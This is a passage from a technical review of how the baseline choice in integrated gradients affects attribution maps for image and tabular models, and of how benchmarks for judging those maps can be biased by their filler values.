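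Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by scoring the network's bias terms as well as its inputs. In the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, their method assigns the whole output of 1 to the leading constant. It needs no baseline, but it gives x no credit, the same result that led Sundararajan and colleagues to introduce a baseline.

### Is the disagreement with the local slope an error?

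Integrated gradients explains the change in output from the baseline to the image, so its scores needn't match the slopes at the image. This reply is especially strong for the corrected function because that function is the sum of one function of x₁ and another of x₂. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1.5 adds 3 to the output and raising x₂ adds 4.5, whichever change comes first. The scores (3, 4.5) are therefore correct for the change from (0, 0), while the gradient (4, 1) describes the effect of a small further change. Srinivas and Fleuret call these two notions global and local attribution and regard both as intuitive.

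The reply is less convincing if the first part of the path lies outside the data. Suppose that both inputs are greater than 1 in every real image, and compare F with a second network, G(x) = 4x₁ + x₂. The two networks give the same output for every real image, and both give 0 for the baseline. At (1.5, 1.5), integrated gradients nevertheless produces different maps:

- For F, the scores are (3, 4.5).
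- For G, the scores are (6, 1.5).

The maps differ only because F has different slopes on inputs that never occur in practice. Both maps are complete, and no test on real images could distinguish the networks. The networks have the same slopes and offset around the image, so weak dependence would require the two maps to be identical.

The difference is still defensible, because F and G are different functions and would disagree about some faded images. That information is useful to someone who expects the model to encounter faded images, but it could mislead a doctor who asks what the model used in an ordinary retinal photograph.

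### Do blurred and mean-colour baselines keep the path realistic?

A blurred or mean-colour baseline seems less extreme than a black one, and its intermediate images often look more like photographs, but they aren't necessarily more familiar to the model. Much of the discussion relies on plausibility rather than measurement. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024), for example, illustrates the concern with a schematic in which the straight path leaves a curved surface representing realistic images, but the schematic doesn't measure how far a real path strays.

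Training on blurred images can also make a blurred baseline less useful. Choi and colleagues claim, without measuring it, that networks trained on blurred copies stay confident about blurred images. If so, the images along the path may resemble the training data, but blurring may remove little of the evidence that the map should explain.

Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar an altered image was to the network by calculating the distance from its internal representation to that of the nearest training image. They also measured how far each replacement rule lowered the logits, as a sign of how much information it removed. Static rules that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data, and none did well at both removing information and keeping the images close to that data.

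The measured images came from deletion and insertion tests, which replace some pixels completely and leave the rest unchanged. Integrated gradients instead gradually changes every pixel that differs between the baseline and the input. The two procedures share only their endpoints, so the scores for fully replaced images apply to the baselines but not to the blends along the path. The measurements also don't include blur, so they can't be used to determine whether it is better than black.

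The monotonicity figures offer a little indirect evidence. The blur path consists of images at decreasing levels of blur, which should be familiar to a network trained with blurred copies. Yet on three of the six networks, confidence rose less steadily along the blur path than along the straight path, by a wide margin on ViT-B/16. The paths tied on Swin-T, and the blur path was slightly better on the other two networks. The blur path therefore had no general advantage, although confidence needn't rise along a path just because its images are familiar.

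Akhtar and Jalwana compared baselines on 2,500 ImageNet images, using the gap between insertion and deletion scores. On ResNet-50, the image's own average colour scored 0.465, black 0.371 and Gaussian noise 0.300, and the order was the same on two other networks. The average colour may have scored highest because its path is more realistic, or because it happens to hide fewer object pixels.

A direct test would apply Picard and colleagues' distance measure to the blends at several values of α for each baseline, then check whether the less familiar images produce the misleading gradients. They may not, because when Miglani and colleagues tested saturation, they got more faithful maps from the early part of the path, where images least resemble photographs.

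## How much can the map change while the prediction stays the same?

The network doesn't use the baseline to classify a photograph, so changing the baseline can change the attribution map without changing the prediction. The map can also change when the same photograph is encoded with different numbers, or when someone alters it too slightly for a person to notice. Only some of this instability comes from the baseline.

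### A different baseline

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports that switching the baseline from zeros to a blurred copy of the input raised the DiffID score of ordinary integrated gradients from 0.156 to 0.304.

Deletion and insertion tests give the model altered images, and its confidence may fall only because the images are unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues introduced DiffID in 2023 to correct for this. DiffID is the area under the insertion test's confidence curve minus the area under the deletion test's. If unfamiliarity lowers both areas by 0.1, the difference stays the same.

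A random ranking should score about zero if both tests fill the missing pixels the same way, because an image that keeps a random 30 per cent of its pixels is the same kind of image whether the test added or removed pixels to produce it. Subtracting one test's score from the other's works less well if one test disturbs the model more, and the choice of filler can still favour some maps.

Changing the baseline can matter as much as changing the method. In the main comparison on the same network, the guided path scored 0.251 from a black baseline, and the blur path scored 0.312. Ordinary integrated gradients with a blurred baseline would therefore score higher than the guided path and nearly as high as the blur path, while still using a straight path.

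However, DiffID measures how well a map ranks pixels, not how much two maps disagree. For the contrast detector F(x) = x₂ − x₁ and the image (0, 1), a black baseline gives the pixel scores (0, 1) and a white one gives (1, 0). If the tests fill removed pixels with mid-grey, removing either pixel first lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, so these opposite maps have the same DiffID. Different DiffID scores therefore show that the baseline changed the ranking, but similar ones wouldn't show that the maps agree.

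### Where the baseline seems to matter less

Some studies find that their results hardly depend on the baseline, but they usually add up many scores before comparing them.

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, contributes to a class such as "zebra". It applies integrated gradients to the network's feature maps, the internal arrays that record where the network detects various patterns. The paper compares an all-zero baseline with random noise and with the average feature map of random images. The test covers five pairs of concept and class, with 200 images per pair, and seven layers in each of three networks.

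The rank correlation with the zero baseline was 0.980 to 0.988 for the average feature map and 0.969 to 0.980 for noise. With the average feature map, the concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, changed by 0.009 to 0.017 on average.

These correlations compare how images rank by concept score, which is a single number per image, so credit could move from one stripe to another without changing the sum. The method also discards negative attributions and rescales the positive ones, which can hide further differences. Zero also has a clearer meaning in these arrays than in a photograph. After a ReLU, it means that the network didn't detect the pattern, whereas a zero pixel in a photograph is black, which is a colour like any other.

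*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, the study of depression detection from brain-wave recordings, also reports stable results. It finds "consistently high" agreement between two baselines' rankings of the 19 electrodes, but shows this only in a plot. Each two-second segment has 19 × 400 = 7,600 scores. The study averages their absolute values over time, then over segments and people, to get one score per electrode. The agreement between these rankings may not extend to the detailed maps, because the study's attributions over time were unstable across people and training runs.

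The choice of baselines may have helped too. The study rescales each electrode's signal to a mean of zero, so a baseline of zero is the average signal. It describes the other baseline as noise around that average in one place and as specific to each person in another. If it was noise, both baselines were centred on the same value.

Results on tabular data are less reassuring. Haug and colleagues tested four methods (integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two based on Shapley values) on five data sets, including movement-sensor readings and card transactions. They replaced the highest-ranked features with noise and measured how far the model's F1 score fell. All four were very sensitive to the baseline, and no baseline was best in every case. The uniform-noise and maximum-distance baselines, which can produce rows unlike any in the data, often performed poorly.

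In two comparisons, however, the choice of baseline made little difference to performance. Constant and blurred baselines performed almost identically, but a table's columns have no natural neighbours, so Haug and colleagues blurred each row under 1,000 random column orders and averaged the results. A stronger blur brings the values closer to a constant. Every baseline also performed equally well on the fraud data, but 99.8 per cent of those transactions belong to one class, and they advise caution because their test doesn't account for this imbalance.

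### A different encoding of the same picture

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two networks that produce the same output for each image from different input values. The first network receives the image as x, and the second receives it as z = x + m, where m is the same array for every image.

A neuron in the first layer of the first network computes w·x + b, where w holds its weights and b is its bias. The second network has the same weights, but its bias is b − w·m. Its neuron therefore computes

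w·z + (b − w·m) = w·x + w·m + b − w·m = w·x + b

The shift cancels in the first layer, so every later layer, every output and every gradient is the same.

Kindermans and colleagues tried this on MNIST digits with a network of three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, which classified 98.3 per cent of the digits correctly. One version of the network received pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other received values from −1 to 0. Plain gradients gave identical maps for the two networks, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different ones. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was a black image, with every pixel set to the smallest value in the data (0 for the first network and −1 for the second).

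They explain the difference by the difference factor, which is x for the first network and x + m for the second when the baseline is zero. The path changes as well. The second network's output at z equals the first network's output at z − m. If its baseline is z′, the difference factor is

x + m − z′ = x − (z′ − m)

and subtracting m from a point on its path gives

z′ + α(x + m − z′) − m = (z′ − m) + α(x − (z′ − m))

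These are the difference factor and the path of the first network with the baseline z′ − m. In the MNIST test, z′ is 0 and m is −1, so the second network's zero baseline corresponds to 1 in the first, which is white. The experiment therefore compares a black baseline with a white one, although the code passes zeros in both cases.

The contrast detector shows how large the effect can be. Its formula doesn't change under this shift, because the two shifts of −1 cancel.

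| Encoding | Image | Scores from zeros | Scores from the data minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| −1 to 0 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Defining black as the data minimum doesn't help if the shift has a pattern. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the biases to cancel it. The checkerboard then appeared in the integrated gradients maps for both baselines. The data minimum is a single number, so the baseline is uniform, and subtracting the checkerboard from it leaves a checkerboard.

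In a two-pixel version, we add m = (1, 0) to every image. The contrast detector becomes F(z) = z₂ − z₁ + 1, and the image (0, 1) becomes (1, 1). If the original data range from 0 to 1, the smallest value in the shifted data is still 0, so a baseline set to that value is still (0, 0). From this baseline, the scores are (−1, 1) instead of (0, 1), and the first pixel's score comes entirely from the shift.

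Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift, m, that makes a chosen picture appear in a map. For gradient times input, they set the gradient multiplied by (x + m) equal to the map they wanted and solved for m. They limited m to values between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The resulting map for the digit contained a hand-drawn cat. The cat also appeared in the maps of integrated gradients with zero and black baselines. SmoothGrad doesn't remove this sensitivity to a shift, because it averages maps from the same underlying method.

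### Moving the baseline with the data

As with normalisation, the remedy is to use a baseline that represents the same picture in both encodings. If the original baseline is x′, the shifted one should be x′ + m. The formula above then gives the same map for every m, whether m is a constant, a checkerboard or an image of a cat. In the two-pixel example, the shifted baseline is (1, 0) and the scores return to (0, 1).

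The reply also explains why integrated gradients doesn't violate the 2017 paper's requirement that networks with identical outputs for every input receive identical maps. The two networks give the same output when each receives its own version of a picture, but they can give different outputs for the same array of numbers, so the requirement doesn't apply to them.

Kindermans and colleagues accept that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many of the methods they tested. They object that this handles only one case and could fail for other transformations of the input. For the constant shifts they tested, though, moving the baseline solves the problem completely, so their experiment is better evidence against using an array of zeros as the default baseline than against integrated gradients itself.

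Kindermans and colleagues' objection is stronger where nobody knows which input represents absence. A user who starts from "black" can work out its value in any encoding, but audio and text may have no equivalent. They also point out that a person would notice a cat in the map of a digit, whereas a pattern planted in the attributions for an audio or language model could easily go unseen. PatternAttribution, one of the methods they tested, kept the same map under every shift without any adjustment by the user. It derives its reference from how inputs vary together in the data, which does not change when the same array is added to every image.

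### A slightly different image

A tiny change to a photograph can also change its map substantially. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani and colleagues searched for tiny changes that alter the map as much as possible without changing the predicted label, and found them for simple gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. In their examples, the altered photograph looks like the original, but the high scores move to areas that a person wouldn't consider important.

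*Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) compares these changes with ordinary adversarial attacks. An ordinary attack pushes the image across the boundary between two classes, while an attack on the map moves the image along the boundary, so the label stays the same. On 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changed the map fastest and the direction that changed the prediction score fastest. They conclude that these directions can be at right angles, so a prediction that resists small changes can still have a fragile map.

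Choi and colleagues measured how much the attack changed the maps of six ImageNet networks when each pixel value could change by at most 8/255 of its range. Each cell below gives the rank correlation between the maps before and after the attack, followed by the share of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels that the two maps have in common.

| Network | Simple gradient | Integrated gradients | Blur path | DeepLIFT |
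|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.014; 18.2% | 0.088; 20.0% | 0.084; 25.3% | 0.139; 24.8% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.008; 18.6% | 0.009; 17.4% | 0.076; 23.3% | 0.018; 18.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.011; 16.7% | 0.010; 15.0% | 0.127; 26.2% | 0.012; 15.1% |
| VGG-16 | 0.014; 18.8% | 0.143; 25.5% | 0.098; 25.3% | 0.108; 25.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.023; 19.6% | 0.018; 17.1% | 0.066; 21.7% | 0.023; 17.2% |
| Swin-T | 0.014; 18.2% | 0.088; 20.0% | 0.084; 25.3% | 0.139; 24.8% |

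The rows for ResNet-18 and Swin-T are identical in every column of both published tables, including the column for Choi and colleagues' unlearning-based method. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network and Swin-T is a transformer, so this is almost certainly a copying error. The tables effectively cover five networks, and it is unclear whether the repeated row belongs to ResNet-18 or Swin-T.

A rank correlation near zero means that the overall order of the pixels has almost disappeared. But if each map has 224 × 224 scores, two unrelated maps would share only about 2 per cent of their top 1,000 pixels, so an overlap of 15 to 26 per cent is still far above chance. Rank correlation gives the order of thousands of low-scoring pixels as much weight as the order of the highest-scoring ones, so it can fall to near zero while part of the visible pattern remains.

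"The same prediction" is also a weaker condition here than in the experiment with shifted data, because the attack only has to preserve the most probable class. The probability of "boat" could fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and by completeness the scores would then have to add up to a different total. Some of the change in the map may therefore correctly reflect a change in the model's confidence.

### Instability from too few steps

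Numerical error can make a map unstable even when the exact scores hardly change. For the one-input network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), ten steps gave an estimate of 0.8 at x = 2 instead of the exact 1. At x = 1.99, the exact score is still 1, but the fifth step lands just before the kink instead of on it, and the estimate jumps to 0.995.

To see how large the error can be, let d = x − x′ be the difference between image and baseline. With m steps, the sum divides the path into stretches of length 1/m and uses the gradient at the end of each stretch for the whole of it. Suppose pixel i's gradient changes with α at a rate of at most Kᵢ. At a distance s before the end of a stretch, the true gradient differs from the one used by at most Kᵢs. Integrating this from s = 0 to s = 1/m gives an error of at most Kᵢ/(2m²) per stretch, and there are m stretches. Multiplying by the difference factor gives

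error in IGᵢ ≤ |dᵢ| × Kᵢ/(2m)

Distance from the baseline also affects Kᵢ, because each unit of α covers more ground on a longer path. By the chain rule, the gradient changes at the rate Σⱼ (∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ) × dⱼ. If L is the model's greatest curvature in any direction on the path, and ‖d‖ is the length of the path, then Kᵢ is at most L‖d‖. Hence

error in IGᵢ ≤ |dᵢ| × L‖d‖/(2m) ≤ L‖d‖²/(2m)

For example, suppose an image's pixel values have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.225. Their average squared distance is 0.45² + 0.225² = 0.253 from black and 0.225² = 0.051 from the mean colour. If the curvature is equal, the bound for a black baseline is five times as large, so guaranteeing the same accuracy would take five times as many steps.

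Choi and colleagues' bound also has the form of a curvature constant times ‖d‖²/(2m). But they define the constant by differentiating with respect to α, so it already depends on the distance, and they equate it with the curvature of the output along the path. That curvature can be zero while individual gradients change. For example, F(x) = x₁² − x₂² is 0 all along the path from the baseline (0, 0) to the image (1, 1), and the exact scores are (1, −1). Ten steps give (1.1, −1.1). The two errors cancel, so the scores pass the completeness check exactly, even though each is 10 per cent too large in magnitude.

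Curvature isn't finite at the kinks of a ReLU network, so a similar argument uses Vᵢ instead, the total amount by which pixel i's gradient rises and falls along the path. Each stretch contributes an error of at most 1/m times the gradient's variation within it. Summing these errors and multiplying by |dᵢ| gives an error in IGᵢ of at most |dᵢ| × Vᵢ/m. In the one-input network at x = 2, the difference factor is 2 and the gradient drops once, from 1 to 0. With ten steps, the bound is 0.2, which equals the actual error in the estimate of 0.8.

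Choi and colleagues used 15 steps by default, fewer than the 20 to 300 that the 2017 paper recommends for most networks. Some of the instability in their table may be numerical error from using too few steps. But when De Santis and colleagues used 20 steps instead of 300, their concept scores changed by less than 0.002 on average on each network. Those scores are sums computed from feature maps, so pixel maps may need more steps.

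### Separating the baseline from the model

Let Gᵢ be pixel i's average gradient, so that its score is dᵢGᵢ. If an attack changes the pixel by δᵢ and the average gradient by ΔGᵢ, while the baseline stays fixed, the score changes by

δᵢGᵢ + dᵢΔGᵢ + δᵢΔGᵢ

The first term is the direct effect on the difference factor. If δᵢ is limited to 8/255, or about 0.03, this effect changes the score of a pixel half the range away from the baseline by at most 6 per cent. Larger changes in that pixel's score must come from the gradients. The direct effect matters more for pixels near the baseline's colour. A pixel value of 0.02 can rise to 0.05 and more than double its score against black, but the score will usually still be small. Such changes reorder the lowest-ranked pixels but have little effect on the visible map.

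In Choi and colleagues' results on EfficientNet, ConvNeXt and ViT, integrated gradients keeps fewer of the top 1,000 pixels than the simple gradient when the image changes, even though a fixed baseline should make the map slightly more stable. When the image moves by δ, the point at position α on the path moves by only αδ, so gradients near the baseline hardly change. The simple gradient is taken at the image itself, which moves by the full δ. Because the simple gradient uses no baseline, a bad baseline can't be the main cause of this fragility.

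The baseline and path still have some influence. On those three networks, the blur path keeps 5 to 11 percentage points more of the top pixels than integrated gradients does. Choi and colleagues' own method, which searches for a baseline close to each image, keeps 35 to 41 per cent across the tables. A model with two inputs shows how the baseline can make the difference:

F(x) = max(3x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 3x₂)

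The images (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) are almost the same, and the output is 4.03 for both. They lie on opposite sides of a kink in the function, where the two pixel values are equal.

| Method | Image (1.01, 1) | Image (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (3.03, 1) | (1, 3.03) |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | (0.03, 1) | (0, 1.03) |

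The path from (0, 0) runs alongside the kink all the way, so a tiny step across the kink reverses the scores, just as it reverses the gradient. The paths from (1, 0) to the two points lie almost entirely on the same side, so the scores barely change. The more stable map isn't necessarily better, though, because this baseline nearly matches the first input and so gives it a score near zero even if the prediction depends on it.

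Ghorbani and colleagues likewise locate the cause in the network, and argue that fragile maps don't show that the attribution methods are broken. If the model's gradients change abruptly between two similar images, a correct map of those gradients has to change too. Training can reduce the problem without changing the baseline. According to *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), networks whose classifications take larger perturbations to change tend to have gradient maps in which structures from the photograph are easier to recognise. This concerns how clear the maps look, so it is only indirect evidence that they would survive an attack.

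## Can a benchmark show which baseline distorts least?

Nobody knows what a correct attribution map of an ordinary photograph looks like, which makes it hard to measure which baseline produces the most accurate maps. Deletion and insertion tests, the most common benchmarks, instead check the map against the model's own output, but these tests also require a baseline.

### How deletion and insertion tests work

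A deletion test replaces the highest-ranked pixels of the photograph with some other value and runs the model again. It repeats this with the next group until no original pixels remain. If the map ranked the important pixels first, the output falls quickly, so a smaller area under the output curve is better.

An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the photograph's pixels, highest-ranked first. A good map makes the output rise quickly, so a larger area under the output curve is better.

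A pixel always has some value, so removing it means choosing a replacement value, or filler. The options for the filler are the same as for the baseline in integrated gradients.

The contrast detector F(x) = x₂ − x₁ shows why this is circular. For the image (0, 1), integrated gradients ranks the bright pixel first with a black baseline and the dark pixel first with a white one. The table gives the model's output before deletion and after each of the two steps.

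| Filler | Map from the black baseline | Map from the white baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| White | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

Whether the filler is black or white, the map from the baseline of the same color scores better than the map from the other baseline. The same is true for insertion.

### The winning map for a linear model

For any linear model, replacing pixel i with the filler value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the pixel's coefficient. Integrated gradients gives the pixel this same score when r is the baseline. Deleting the pixels with the largest drops first produces the smallest area under the deletion curve, so integrated gradients gets the best possible deletion score when its baseline matches the filler.

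Averaging the test over several fillers doesn't remove the problem, because the best ranking then follows wᵢ(xᵢ − r̄ᵢ), where r̄ᵢ is the average filler value. For example, a test that averages over black and white fillers favours a mid-grey baseline.

Picard and colleagues prove two special cases. They show that gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero are both optimal when the filler is zero. Two methods that don't use gradients are also optimal: occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, and RISE, which averages the model's output over randomly masked images.

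Their second case adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are now optimal, but the sign is wrong. The noise averages 0.5, so it raises the output by wᵢ/2 on average when wᵢ is positive. Deleting the pixels with the most negative coefficients first therefore gives the lowest deletion score, and ranking by the plain gradient gives the highest, which is the worst.

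The effect is easy to check with F(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and the image (0.2, 0.9), which gives an output of 1.5. The plain gradient ranks x₁ first because 3 is greater than 1, but gradient times input ranks x₂ first because it scores x₁ at 0.6 and x₂ at 0.9. Each number in the table is the sum of the average outputs after the two deletions, so lower is better.

| What happens to a deleted pixel | x₁ first (plain gradient) | x₂ first (gradient times input) |
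|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Add noise between 0 and 1 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Subtract noise between 0 and 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The plain gradient scores best only when the test subtracts the noise. If the noise averaged zero, every ranking would have the same expected score. The error doesn't affect the broader conclusion that the filler determines which method scores best, since wᵢxᵢ scores best with zero filler and −wᵢ with added noise.

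The proposition also assumes that noise is added to a pixel, whereas the uniform rule in the experiments replaces the pixel with noise. For a linear model, replacing pixels with uniform noise favours integrated gradients with a mid-grey baseline.

### What happens on real networks

A deep network isn't linear, so its best ranking has no simple formula. Picard and colleagues instead measured the filler's effect by running deletion tests on a ResNet-50 with over 15 attribution methods and more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The order of the methods changed considerably from one filler to another, so a researcher could make a method look better by choosing a suitable filler.

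On the ResNet, insertion gave steadier rankings than deletion across 11 fillers and 14,000 explanations, and deletion was unreliable. On a vision transformer, with nine fillers and 6,000 explanations, deletion was also unreliable, and insertion was less steady than on the ResNet.

These experiments show that changing the filler can change which attribution method scores best, so a comparison of baselines that uses a single filler isn't reliable either. They don't directly compare baselines for integrated gradients, because every method ran with its default settings.

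The insertion rankings are steadier, but about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images that were strongly off-distribution for the network, while most of the deletion score came from fairly familiar images. Insertion starts with an image made only of filler, so Picard and colleagues suggest that it favours whichever map brings the image closer to the network's training distribution fastest. That would explain why the filler matters less, but it would also mean that the test partly measures how the network handles off-distribution images. The explanation is plausible, although the experiment shows only that stable rankings and off-distribution images occur together.

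Deletion scores are hard to interpret, even though most of the score comes from images that are still largely intact. The difficulty comes from the trade-off that Picard and colleagues found between removing information and keeping images familiar. A filler that leaves evidence for the class behind can keep the output high even when the map correctly identified the important pixels, while one that makes the image strange can lower the output even when the deleted pixels were unimportant.

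Filling the gaps with plausible content from a generative model doesn't solve this. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes it, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's output barely changes, so the correct map gets a poor score. Picard and colleagues deleted pixels from one photograph using a random mask and, separately, a structured one. The generative model produced nearly the same picture from each, so the two masks would get similar deletion scores despite selecting different pixels.

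Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't remove the dependence on the filler either. Blücher and colleagues proposed this difference under the name Symmetric Relevance Gain and found that it ranked six methods fairly consistently. When Picard and colleagues tried it with 12 methods and 10 fillers, the rankings still changed with the filler. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's fillers, which removed little information. The gains in DiffID for blurred and mean-colour baselines may also depend on the filler.

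### When the filler matches the baseline

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares baselines directly. Sturmfels and colleagues computed maps for 1,000 correctly classified photographs and deleted the highest-ranked pixels by replacing them with either a mean value or their blurred values. They tracked the logit of the correct class as a fraction of its original value and included a random ranking as a control.

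Baselines drawn from the training images or from uniform noise did better than most others in both tests. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test deleted pixels by blurring them, where it matched the other two.

The linear formula predicts this advantage. The baseline and the filler used the same blur, so each pixel's difference factor was exactly how much the pixel changed when the test deleted it. The training-image baseline may have had a similar advantage in the other test. In a linear model, averaging over many training images gives the same map as using their mean image, which is close to the filler if the test takes its mean from the training set. The training-image baseline's good result with the blur filler is stronger evidence, because that filler doesn't match it.

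Sturmfels and colleagues also ask whether a uniform noise baseline would do better with a noise filler, and whether a training image baseline would do better with a filler taken from other photographs, but they leave both experiments for future work. Running every baseline with every filler would show how much of each score comes from the baseline matching the filler. If a baseline also did well with fillers unlike itself, that would be stronger evidence that it is better.

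Another weakness of single-pixel deletion is that the neighbours of a missing pixel reveal roughly what it was. Sturmfels and colleagues therefore also replaced a whole box around the attribution map's centre of mass. In this test, all the baselines performed similarly and only slightly better than a random map. The researchers suggest this is because objects tend to be in the middle of photographs, so even a random map has its centre near the object.

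### Why looking at the map isn't enough

People comparing attribution maps by eye usually prefer the one that outlines the object. This assumes that the model uses the object, which is often what they are using the map to find out.

Sturmfels and colleagues use altered MNIST digits to demonstrate the problem. They set the brightness of a patch in the top left corner to 255 × y/9, where y is the digit's label, so the patch is black for a 0, has a brightness of 85 for a 3, and is white for a 9. A network trained on these images exceeds 99 per cent accuracy by relying heavily on the patch, which they confirmed by removing it from the test images.

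They then compared a map from a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, with one from expected gradients, which used training images as baselines. The edge detector's map traces the digit and looks like a sensible explanation, while the expected gradients map highlights the corner. Someone who judged the maps by appearance would choose the edge detector's and miss what the network had learned.

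The corner patch could also show how a baseline hides features of its own colour. Integrated gradients from a black baseline must give the patch a score of zero in every image of a 0, even though the network uses the patch's darkness to identify the digit. A white baseline would do the same in every image of a 9. Averaging over all ten digits would make both failures look smaller, so a benchmark of this kind should report each digit separately.

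Comparing maps from trained and randomised networks, as Adebayo and colleagues did, isn't conclusive either. Sturmfels and colleagues scattered noise across the digits and made its brightness encode the label. Expected gradients then produced similar maps for a random network and for a trained one with over 99 per cent accuracy, even though highlighting the noise was correct for the trained network.

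### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues designed a test that avoids evaluating a network on images unlike its training data. It deletes the highest-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, trains a new network on what remains, and measures how far accuracy falls. A large drop means the deleted pixels contained information that the new network couldn't get from the remaining pixels.

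Retraining separates the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar, altered images, but it measures what information the data contain rather than which features the original network uses. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the result can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose two pixels always have equal values, and the original network computes F(x) = x₁. A correct map gives all the credit to x₁. If we delete x₁ and retrain, the new network learns to use x₂, and its accuracy doesn't change. The correct map therefore looks worthless, and a map that wrongly gives all the credit to x₂ gets the same result.

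This problem is hard to avoid in photographs because neighbouring pixels are often nearly equal. The test also needs a filler for the deleted pixels. If a map marks the whole outline of an object, deleting those pixels leaves a flat patch in the shape of the object, and the new network could learn the class from that patch.

The test also requires training several networks for every map and every proportion of deleted pixels, which takes a lot of compute. It is still used, though, and *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compares attribution methods on tabular data, includes a version of it.

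### Planting the right answer

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building data in which they know the relevant features in advance. They train a network on the data and compare its attribution maps with those features. CLEVR-XAI, an early example, uses rendered scenes and object masks.

The answer key is accurate only if the network uses only the planted features. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) overlays circles, squares and triangles on crowded drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books. It assumes that a correct map highlights only the shape, because the backgrounds don't predict which shape was added.

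That assumption can fail when a background pixel helps the network without predicting the class. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses 64 by 64 images of block shapes in smoothed noise. Because smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, a network can use the noise around a shape to estimate and subtract the noise on top of it. The answer key contains only the shape, so any attribution to those background pixels counts as an error. A baseline that suppressed attribution to the background could therefore score well while leaving out part of what the network does.

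Highlighting a planted feature doesn't prove that a map is good either. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark. In a second, half of each class had it, and in a third, none did. The network trained on the first set clearly relied on the watermark, because its AUROC, a measure of how well it separated the classes, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common in both classes.

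Integrated gradients and four other methods highlighted the watermark for all three networks. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the share of attribution that the watermark's area received, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3 per cent. Some of the attribution to the watermark in the second network may be correct, since it may have learned to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. Even so, a benchmark with only the first network would have made all five methods look successful.

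Clark and colleagues also found much less attribution on the watermark when they encoded bright pixels with small numbers instead of large ones. They ran the methods with default settings. If those included a zero baseline, the difference factor in integrated gradients would produce this pattern, because a bright watermark would be far from zero in one encoding and close to it in the other. Repeating the experiment with a baseline that changes with the encoding would show how much of the effect comes from the baseline.

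### When the answer key has a baseline

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the network's weights by hand so that there is no doubt about what it has learned. One of their tests covers features for which zero is a meaningful value, such as a heart rate of zero. They state that an attribution method should ideally give such a feature a non-zero score.

The test's answer key, however, defines a feature's importance as the model's output minus its output with that feature set to zero, so a feature that is already zero has no importance. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also gives such a feature zero importance. This is the mistake the test describes, yet the method's error is 0.000. Gradient times input has an error of 11.899, so the test does detect other failures, but it can't detect when a method wrongly gives zero importance to a feature whose value is zero.

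A different ground truth can favour a method that uses no baseline. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) divide each feature of a table into 100 steps between 0 and 1. They define a feature's importance as how much the output falls when the feature decreases by one step. The plain gradient gets a similarity score of 0.980 out of 1, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline gets 0.642.

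For such a small step, the change in output is approximately 0.01 times the gradient, so the answer key is almost the gradient itself. Using this key avoids choosing a baseline value, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues intended, but the key measures sensitivity to a small change, which isn't what integrated gradients is meant to explain.

The same benchmark includes black-and-white silhouettes of the artificial birds in FunnyBirds. To measure a wing's importance, it sets the wing's pixels to zero, which is also the value of the background and of the integrated gradients baseline. Despite this match, integrated gradients gets a similarity score of only 0.380, almost the same as the plain gradient's 0.378. Although matching the filler to the baseline guarantees the best score for a linear model, integrated gradients can still score poorly on a deep network.

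Both benchmarks run integrated gradients from a single baseline on these tests, so their scores compare attribution methods, not baselines. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* does compare baselines, using small tables built so that only some features determine the label. It tries constant baselines across the whole range of valid values. Zero, black, white and random baselines all have higher errors than the paper's own choice, the input for which the model's predictions are most evenly spread.

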